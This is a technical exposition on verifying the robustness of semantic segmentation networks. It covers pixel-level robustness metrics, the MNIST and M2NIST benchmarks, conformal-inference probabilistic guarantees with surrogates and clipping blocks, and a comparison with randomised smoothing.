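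An attack can separate many of the real failures from the unproven cases. The network labels every pixel in each image $x_0 + V\lambda$ that the attacker tries, so a single run tests all the unknown pixels. Any pixel whose label changes has a confirmed counterexample. Reporting these pixels separately would make segmentation results comparable with those for classifiers.

### Robustness value and robustness sensitivity

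The robustness value is the percentage of pixels that the verifier has proved robust:

$$RV = 100 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{robust}}}{N_{\text{pixels}}}.$$

Robustness sensitivity is the average number of output pixels without a guarantee per attacked input pixel:

$$RS = \frac{N_{\text{non-robust}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

Suppose an attack darkens two pixels of a picture of four by five pixels, and the verifier returns these verdicts, with R for robust, N for non-robust and U for unknown:

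$$\begin{matrix} R & R & R & R & R \\ R & U & U & R & R \\ R & U & N & R & R \\ R & R & R & R & R \end{matrix}$$

Sixteen of the 20 pixels are robust, so the robustness value is 80%. Four pixels lack a guarantee and the attack changes two pixels, so the robustness sensitivity is $4/2 = 2$.

The sensitivity can improve even when fewer labels keep their guarantee. If the attack darkens four pixels and six labels lose their guarantee, the robustness value worsens to 70%, but the sensitivity improves to 1.5. Once the number of attacked pixels is known, the sensitivity gives no information beyond the robustness value, because both then depend only on how many pixels are robust.

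A robustness value of 80% guarantees that at least 80% of the labels stay the same in every feasible picture. Even the worst picture may keep many more, because the remaining pixels need not all change labels in the same picture. For example, suppose there are 100 pixels, and each changes its label only in a different hundredth of a coefficient's range. None of them is robust, so the robustness value is 0%, but no feasible picture has more than one changed label.

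The robustness value also gives every pixel the same weight. In a 720 by 960 pixel street image, a distant pedestrian may cover 200 pixels, and losing all of them lowers the value by 0.03 percentage points. A network that labels every pixel "background" has a robustness value of 100% if its labels are compared with its own original labels.

### Robust intersection-over-union

Intersection-over-union, or IoU, is a common measure of segmentation accuracy that gives small objects more weight. For one class, it divides the number of pixels that have this label in both of two label arrays by the number that have it in at least one of them. Averaging over the classes makes a small digit count as much as a large background. Pal and colleagues prefer such a measure for robustness because an object is recognised from a cluster of pixels, and a single pixel rarely decides what it is. They define the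 robust IoU of a picture with $L$ labels as

$$R_{IoU} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{p=1}^{L} IoU_p,$$

where $IoU_p$ compares the verified labels with the reference labels for class $p$.

Their worked example is a picture of four by four pixels in which three pixels belong to the digit 1 and 13 to the background. The attack darkens two pixels from 254 to 253, and Pal and colleagues assume that the network then labels two background pixels "7". The robustness value is $14/16$, or 87.5%, and the robustness sensitivity is $2/2 = 1$. The digit 1 keeps all its pixels, the background keeps 11 of 13, and the label "7" has no pixel in common with the original, so

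$$R_{IoU} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{3} + \frac{11}{13} + \frac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.615.$$

The stray label accounts for most of the loss. Without it, the average over the two original classes would be 0.923. Pal and colleagues require a robustness value of at least 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8 in this example, so the network fails both tests.

The definition assumes one array of verified labels, but an unknown pixel has several possible labels. Leaving unknown pixels out of every class can make the IoU too high. Suppose the two changed pixels are unknown and might be labelled "1". Counting only robust pixels gives the digit 1 an IoU of $3/3$, although it could be $3/5$ in some feasible picture. The denominator of a guaranteed lower bound has to include every pixel that might receive the label.

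The example's formula and property file also define the attack differently. The formula uses one coefficient for both darkened pixels, but the property file lets each pixel vary independently from 253 to 254, so the file covers more images than the formula allows.

### Networks that are easier to verify

A segmentation network usually shrinks the picture in steps, then enlarges the result to full size so that it can label each original pixel. The enlarging layers were new to verification in 2021. A transposed convolution multiplies a small grid of weights by each value of a small array and adds the results into a larger array. A dilated convolution spreads its weights apart, so a 3 by 3 grid with a spacing of four covers 9 by 9 pixels. Both operations are linear apart from a constant, so they transform an ImageStar exactly, as an ordinary convolution does.

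*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* tested several architectures on datasets including M2NIST. The best design used average pooling, few ReLU layers, and transposed convolution for upsampling. Networks built this way could reach a high IoU and were more robust to attack and easier to verify.

The gain in robustness is hard to interpret. The robustness value counts only pixels that the verifier proves robust, so it rises when the network becomes more stable or when the verifier becomes more precise. Attacking the unproven pixels would help distinguish the two effects.

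### The MNIST and M2NIST benchmark

Pal and colleagues published eight networks as test problems, five from the 2021 study and three newly trained. The networks' accuracy on unperturbed pictures was as follows:

| Network | Correct pixels | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| mnist_21_iou83 | 96.88% | 0.8335 |
| mnist_avg_21 | 97.28% | 0.8675 |
| mnist_16 | 96.93% | 0.8376 |
| m2nist_avg_iou62 | 96.61% | 0.6210 |
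| m2nist_avg_iou75 | 98.03% | 0.7502 |
| m2nist_iou72_24 | 97.86% | 0.7271 |
| m2nist_avg_22 | 97.97% | 0.7495 |
| m2nist_avg_24 | 97.07% | 0.8321 |

The M2NIST network with the highest mean IoU labels fewer pixels correctly than three of the other four. Most pixels in these images are background, so a network can label nearly all pixels correctly and still segment the digits poorly.

Pal and colleagues verified the three MNIST networks on 100 random digits with the approximate ImageStar method. The attack darkened one to five pixels whose values were above 150, each by at most one brightness step. They report an attack strength of 1, the full step, but not the width of the coefficient's range.

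The average robustness value stayed above 99.98%, so at worst an average of about 0.12 of the 784 labels per picture lacked a proof. Both the robustness value and the robust IoU fell as the number of attacked pixels grew, though the robust IoU stayed at about 0.97 or higher. The robustness sensitivity followed no consistent trend, which is unsurprising because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator can both grow.

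Judging by these figures, Pal and colleagues must in practice have compared the labels with the network's own original output, as Hashemi and colleagues do, rather than with the correct labels. The networks label only about 97% of the pixels correctly, so 99.98% of the pixels can hardly have kept a correct label. The robust IoU is also far above the networks' ordinary IoU.

The results provide little evidence about robustness to disturbances a person would notice, because changing five pixels by one brightness step each is an extremely weak attack. For M2NIST, Pal and colleagues published the networks and their accuracy but no verification results.

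### Larger networks since then

Medical scans are a natural application because their disturbances have physical causes. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) points out that a model trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays may do much worse on another's, possibly because of differences in imaging technology. It verifies U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, over sets that may contain infinitely many perturbed scans.

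The largest networks have so far received only statistical guarantees, computed from sampled coefficients. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper by the same group, developed this approach for modern segmentation networks, and Hashemi and colleagues extended it to attacks on more pixels. Their networks include one with 14.8 million parameters for chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels and two for street scenes, one with 12.5 million parameters for the CamVid dataset and one with 65.9 million for Cityscapes. The CamVid network computes 8.3 million scores per picture, 140 times as many as a network for M2NIST. NNV's developers report that α,β-CROWN and NNV's star-set method ran out of memory on networks of this kind.

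## Probabilistic guarantees from sampled coefficients

Running a large network once takes little compute, even when computing its reachable set is infeasible. A program can draw a coefficient vector $\lambda$ at random, build the image $x_0 + V\lambda$ and record the scores. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the scores vary, but not how far they might go for coefficients outside the sample. Hashemi and colleagues address this with conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample to compute a bound that will very probably hold for a new random draw.

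### One bound for all the outputs

The user first chooses a probability distribution on the coefficient box. In the simplest choice, each coefficient is uniform over its range and independent of the others. The method then draws two separate samples of coefficient vectors and runs the network on all of them.

The training sample provides a centre $c$, which is the average output, and a scale $\tau_k$ for each output $k$. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, this scale is the largest distance from the centre that the output reaches in the sample. The second sample, of size $m$, is for calibration. Each of its outputs $y$ receives a nonconformity score, which measures how far it lies from the centre:

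$$R = \max_k \frac{|y_k - c_k|}{\tau_k}.$$

The method sorts the $m$ scores and takes the $\ell$-th smallest, $R_\ell$, as its threshold. A new output whose score is at most $R_\ell$ satisfies

$$c_k - \tau_k R_\ell \ \le\ y_k\ \le\ c_k + \tau_k R_\ell \quad \text{for every } k.$$

These ranges form a hyper-rectangle, a box in the space of outputs.

Suppose a network computes scores for "road" and "pavement" at a single pixel, with centre (3, 1) and scales (0.5, 0.2). The output (3.4, 0.9) lies 0.8 scales from the centre in the first score and 0.5 in the second, so its nonconformity score is the larger value, 0.8. If the threshold is 1.2, "road" ranges from 2.4 to 3.6 and "pavement" from 0.76 to 1.24. The ranges do not overlap, so the pixel is robust for all outputs within this box.

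Taking the maximum reduces millions of outputs to one number per image. The alternative is to bound each output separately and add up the probabilities that an output falls outside its range. The network for CamVid street scenes computes 8.3 million outputs, so if each range missed 0.1% of samples, the sum would exceed 8,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. For the sum to be 0.1%, each range could miss only about one sample in eight billion, and confirming that would take tens of billions of samples.

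### Coverage and confidence

If all draws are independent and come from the same distribution, a new score is equally likely to fall in any of the $m+1$ positions among the calibration scores. It is therefore at most $R_\ell$ with probability $\ell/(m+1)$. With 8,000 samples and rank 7,999, this probability is 99.975%.

This figure is an average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. The user has only one, and it may contain too few large scores, which makes the threshold too low. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new draw's score does not exceed the user's threshold, and confidence is the probability of drawing a calibration sample that gives at least the stated coverage.

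The confidence follows from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the value that a new score exceeds with probability 0.1%. The threshold covers 99.9% of draws or less only if it is no larger than $q$. For rank 7,999 of 8,000, this means that at most one calibration score exceeds $q$. Each score does so independently with probability 0.001, so the chance is

$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.999^{7999} \approx 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.003.$$

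With 99.7% confidence, then, the box contains the outputs of more than 99.9% of draws. For a general rank and a permitted miss probability $\epsilon$, the confidence is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-\ell} \binom{m}{i}\,\epsilon^i\,(1-\epsilon)^{m-i}.$$

Hashemi and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of the Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $m+1-\ell$, which describes how the coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. The size of the network and the number of coefficients do not appear in the formula and affect only how wide the ranges become.

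Hashemi and colleagues tested the guarantee on a network with 60 hidden layers, 784 inputs and two outputs. They used 200,000 calibration samples and rank 199,998, which gives 99.99% coverage with 99.99995% confidence. Out of a million new draws, 13 fell outside the box, close to the theoretical expectation of 15.

The confidence applies to one picture at a time. Over 200 pictures, each with its own calibration sample and a 0.3% risk that coverage is below 99.9%, there is a 45% chance that at least one falls short. The stated confidence no longer holds if a user draws several calibration samples for the same picture and keeps the most favourable one.

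### Adding a surrogate network

A single threshold for millions of outputs can make the ranges unnecessarily wide. If one output often reaches twice its scale, the threshold is about 2, and every other output's range doubles too.

*Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* reduces this effect with a surrogate, a small ReLU network $g$ that imitates the large network $f$ on the feasible set. The surrogate takes the $r$ coefficients as input, and NNV, the star-set verifier, computes a set that contains its outputs for every vector in the coefficient box. The calibration sample then measures the error

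$$q(\lambda) = f(x_0 + V\lambda) - g(\lambda),$$

and conformal inference bounds this error by a hyper-rectangle. Since $f$ equals $g$ plus the error, adding every point of the hyper-rectangle to every point of the surrogate's set gives a set for the large network. It has the same coverage and confidence as the hyper-rectangle.

If the errors are a tenth as large as the variation in the outputs, a threshold of 2 doubles only the errors' contribution to the range. A poor surrogate has large errors and so produces wide ranges, but the guarantee still holds.

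A surrogate with 8.3 million outputs is hard to train, so the method first finds a few directions that describe most of the output. From the training outputs $z_1, \dots, z_t$, it finds the unit vector $a$ that maximises the average of $(a \cdot z_j)^2$. It then subtracts each output's component along $a$ and repeats the search on what is left. This procedure, called deflation, avoids computing the covariance matrix of the output's entries, which standard principal component analysis uses. For CamVid, that matrix would need about 275 terabytes in single precision. With $N$ directions as the columns of a matrix $A$, the surrogate predicts only $N$ numbers, and multiplying them by $A$ approximates the full output. Whatever the $N$ directions leave out counts as error and widens the hyper-rectangle.

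The combined set can also preserve relations between scores, such as "road" always scoring a fixed amount above "pavement". But Hashemi and colleagues label pixels by comparing separate score ranges, so a surrogate improves the labels only if it narrows those ranges. On the Cityscapes street scenes the surrogate made little difference, and they used the plain hyper-rectangle there because it takes less time.

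### The clipping block

The surrogate becomes harder to train when there are many coefficients, and NNV runs out of memory on the surrogate itself. Hashemi and colleagues therefore replace it with what they call a clipping block, a step that needs no trained network.

They take the convex hull of the sampled training outputs, which contains all weighted averages of these outputs. For a new picture, they run the original network and move its output to the closest point of the hull:

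$$g(\lambda) = A\ \mathrm{CLP}\big(A^{\top} f(x_0 + V\lambda)\big).$$

Here $A^{\top}$ reduces the output to $N$ numbers, CLP moves the result into the hull of the reduced training outputs, and $A$ restores the full size. The clipped output always lies in the hull, so no set needs to be passed through any network.

With a single output, the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest training values. If these are 1 and 4, a new output of 3 stays where it is, and an output of 4.3 moves to 4, with an error of 0.3. The calibration sample determines how much to widen the interval to allow for such errors.

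For a full network, the final range of output $k$ is

$$\mathrm{lb}_k + c_k - \sigma_k \ \le\ y_k\ \le\ \mathrm{ub}_k + c_k + \sigma_k,$$

where $\mathrm{lb}_k$ and $\mathrm{ub}_k$ are the lowest and highest values of that output in the hull, $c_k$ is now the centre of the errors, and $\sigma_k$ is the error bound. (An appendix to the paper also writes the error set with weights that add up to 1. That would describe a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, but the ranges above belong to a hyper-rectangle.)

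Finding the closest point in the hull means optimising one weight per training output, about 4,000 in these experiments. Hashemi and colleagues minimise the largest difference in any component, which makes the problem a linear program. When they tried minimising the straight-line distance on retinal scans, the computation ran out of memory on a machine with 540 gigabytes.

The clipping block works for any set of perturbations that a program can sample, including $\ell_2$ balls over the whole image. But its hull extends only as far as the sampled outputs, whereas NNV computes the trained surrogate's output set over the entire coefficient box. If one of the surrogate's scores falls steadily as each coefficient increases, that set includes the score at the corner of the box where all the decreases add up, even though no sample was near that corner.

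### The experiments of 2025

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, on retinal scans from the OCTA-500 dataset and on two sets of street scenes.

| Dataset | Input values | Output scores | Parameters | Method | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung Segmentation | 262,144 | 262,144 | 14.8 million | clipping block | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 | 92,416 | 92,416 | 5.5 million | clipping block | 9.8 min |
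| CamVid | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 12.5 million | clipping block | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | 6,291,456 | 2,490,368 | 65.9 million | hyper-rectangle only | 3.5 min |

The first three experiments used 8,000 calibration samples and rank 7,999. Cityscapes used 921 samples and rank 920, which lowers the coverage to 99%. The paper gives a confidence of 99.7% for all four experiments, but for Cityscapes the formula gives 99.9%.

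One group of tests darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, with a separate coefficient for each colour channel and a perturbation level of 5/255. In the largest examples shown, the attack affects 6% of the pixels and uses 5,544 coefficients for a retinal scan, 15,726 for an X-ray and 124,416 for a CamVid image. Another group perturbed whole images, within an $\ell_2$ ball for X-rays and CamVid images and an $\ell_\infty$ ball for retinal scans.

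Hashemi and colleagues show the robustness values for these three datasets, averaged over 200 pictures, only as curves. For Cityscapes, they report that between 0.064% and 0.076% of the pixels had no guarantee, which corresponds to a robustness value above 99.9%.

The running time depends mainly on the network's speed and the number of samples, and only slightly on the perturbation's strength or the number of coefficients. However, each picture needs its own calibration sample. Testing 200 CamVid pictures at one setting takes about 61 hours.

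To see how loose the bounds were, Hashemi and colleagues drew a million further perturbations of one CamVid picture. The total width of the ranges the outputs covered was 53% of the total width of the computed ranges. Outputs fell outside the computed ranges at a rate of about three in a million, and Hashemi and colleagues take this nonzero rate as a sign that the bounds are fairly tight. It is still far below the 1,000 in a million that the guarantee allows, and below the 250 in a million expected at rank 7,999 for the errors alone. The rate is probably this low because the method adds the largest errors to the most extreme points of the hull, although the two seldom occur together.

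Tumlin and colleagues applied conformal inference to an object detector, TinyYOLO, in 2026. They randomly chose three of the 72 properties in a verification benchmark, each with a perturbation radius of 1/255. With 9,230 calibration samples per property, they reached 99.9% for both coverage and confidence, and confirmed each property in about two minutes. They note that the computed set is not an over-approximation and may omit the outputs of some inputs. A "verified" result from this method is therefore weaker than one from an exact or approximate star-set method.

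### Rare failures and the sampling distribution

Suppose an image has five coefficients, and a pixel changes label only when all five are in the top tenth of their ranges. If the coefficients are drawn independently and uniformly, this happens with probability $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. A guarantee of 99.9% coverage allows a failure rate a hundred times higher, so it cannot rule out this failure. There is a 92% chance that none of the 8,000 calibration draws lands in the failing region. The method may well classify the pixel as robust, even though an attacker who controls the coefficients can change its label at will.

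More samples help only to a point. If coverage is above 99.999%, the output set must include some failing outputs, so the pixel no longer counts as robust. Reaching that coverage at the same confidence takes about 800,000 samples, a hundred times as many. If the running time grew in proportion, one CamVid picture would take about 30 hours. With ten coefficients instead of five, the failing region has a probability of $10^{-10}$, which makes sampling impractical.

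Many small effects can cause the same problem without any sharp threshold. Suppose a score depends linearly on $r$ independent, uniform coefficients that all have the same effect. The largest possible fall from its value at the centre of the box is $\sqrt{3r}$ standard deviations, but 99.9% of draws produce a fall of less than about 3.1 standard deviations. For the 124,416 coefficients of the CamVid example, the largest fall is 611 standard deviations, so a bound that covers 99.9% of draws needs to allow for only about half a per cent of it. High robustness values under thousands of independent random coefficients are thus weak evidence of robustness to an attack that chooses them jointly.

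Coverage directly addresses how often a disturbance leads to a wrong label, which is the relevant question when the disturbance has a physical cause. But its accuracy depends on how well the sampling distribution matches the real one. If the real distribution never makes any group of coefficient vectors more than $K$ times as likely as the sampling distribution does, the miss probability grows by at most a factor of $K$. With $K = 10$, a coverage of 99.9% under the sampling distribution still guarantees at least 99% under the real one. But the factors multiply across independent coefficients. If values near the upper bound are twice as likely in reality for each of ten coefficients, $K$ is 1,024, and the same 99.9% coverage guarantees nothing because the bound on the miss probability exceeds 100%.

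Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured how strongly such estimates depend on the distribution. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 16/255 per pixel value and computed what share of its normal accuracy a classifier kept. An ordinary ResNet18 kept 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise, 76.29% under a distribution they had trained to cause errors, and none under AutoAttack. A ResNet18 trained to resist attacks kept 99.84% under uniform noise, 95.59% under the learned distribution and 51.53% under AutoAttack.

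The learned distribution is a mixture of Gaussians over coarse patterns, which the method enlarges to the size of the picture. Wang and colleagues define their measure as the lowest accuracy over all admissible distributions. If these included distributions that always produce the worst perturbation, the measure would equal worst-case robustness. The 76.29% therefore depends on the kind of distribution they chose to learn, and a more flexible kind might give a lower figure.

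The same idea can make conformal inference stricter, because the user may choose any distribution on the coefficient box. In the example with five coefficients, suppose each takes its highest value in 30% of draws and is uniform otherwise. The failing region then has a probability of $0.37^5$, or about 0.7%, so the pixel cannot be called robust under a valid guarantee of 99.9% coverage. This works because the failure lies near a corner of the box. A distribution that favours the corners would sample a failure in the middle less often. In either case, a gradient attack on the coefficients before calibration is a useful safeguard. Tumlin and colleagues also search for counterexamples first, but at random, so their search will tend to miss the same rare failures as the calibration sample.

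### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it covers every picture in an $\ell_2$ ball. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced it for classifiers in 2019, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted it to segmentation in 2021. The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and gives each pixel the label that the network returns most often under this noise. The result is a new, smoothed network. If a pixel receives its label with probability at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is above one half, the smoothed network keeps the label for every picture within the distance

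$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This is because moving the picture only shifts the distribution of noisy pictures around it. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy pictures that receive the label from those that don't, and the shift is straight towards that boundary. After a shift of length $s$, the label's probability is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - s/\sigma)$, which falls to one half when $s = r$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius $r$ is 0.169.

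This argument relies less on sampling than conformal inference does. A program has to estimate from samples whether the label's probability reaches $\tau$, so the result holds with a stated confidence, but a proof then extends it to the whole ball. The guarantee does not apply to the original network. According to the NNV3 documentation, it would apply only if $\sigma = 0$, which shrinks the ball to a single image.

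The method abstains on a pixel if the noise is too strong for its label to reach the required probability. Hashemi and colleagues compared the share of such pixels on Cityscapes with the share that conformal inference left unknown. Their comparison also includes an adaptive version of smoothing that Anani and colleagues developed in 2024.

| $\sigma$ | $\tau$ | Radius | Fischer and colleagues | Anani and colleagues | Conformal inference |
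|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.223 | 14% | 10% | 0.068% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.337 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.411 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.543 | 22% | 18% | 0.073% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.822 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The columns differ greatly because they measure different things. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ changes a typical pixel value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and smoothing abstains where the network doesn't classify the noisy pictures consistently enough. Conformal inference runs the network on random pictures from the ball. A random perturbation of length 0.822, spread over 6.3 million input values, changes each by less than a tenth of a step, which helps explain why almost all labels stay the same. An attacker could put the whole length into a single pixel value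 and change it by 210 steps. Smoothing's guarantee covers that picture, but conformal inference would almost never sample it.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the program must run the network many times and then test every pixel, with a correction for the number of tests. In their slides, researchers at ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, call this too inefficient for practical use. They propose networks with a known Lipschitz constant $K$, so that a change of length $s$ in the picture changes the output by at most $Ks$. Certification then becomes a knapsack problem, in which changing each pixel's label uses a certain amount of the attacker's limited budget.

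To overturn a lead of $d$ between two scores at a pixel, the output there must change by at least $d/\sqrt{2}$, which is a squared change of at least $d^2/2$. The squared changes at all the pixels can add up to at most $(Ks)^2$, where $s$ is the length of the perturbation. With $K = 1$, $s = 0.25$ and a lead of 0.1 at every pixel, the total is at most 0.0625 and each changed label requires at least 0.005, so the attacker can change at most 12 labels. This bound holds for the worst picture in the ball and for the original network. A verifier that used the same quantities to judge each pixel separately could not guarantee any label, because the total is large enough to change any single one, and the robustness value would be zero.
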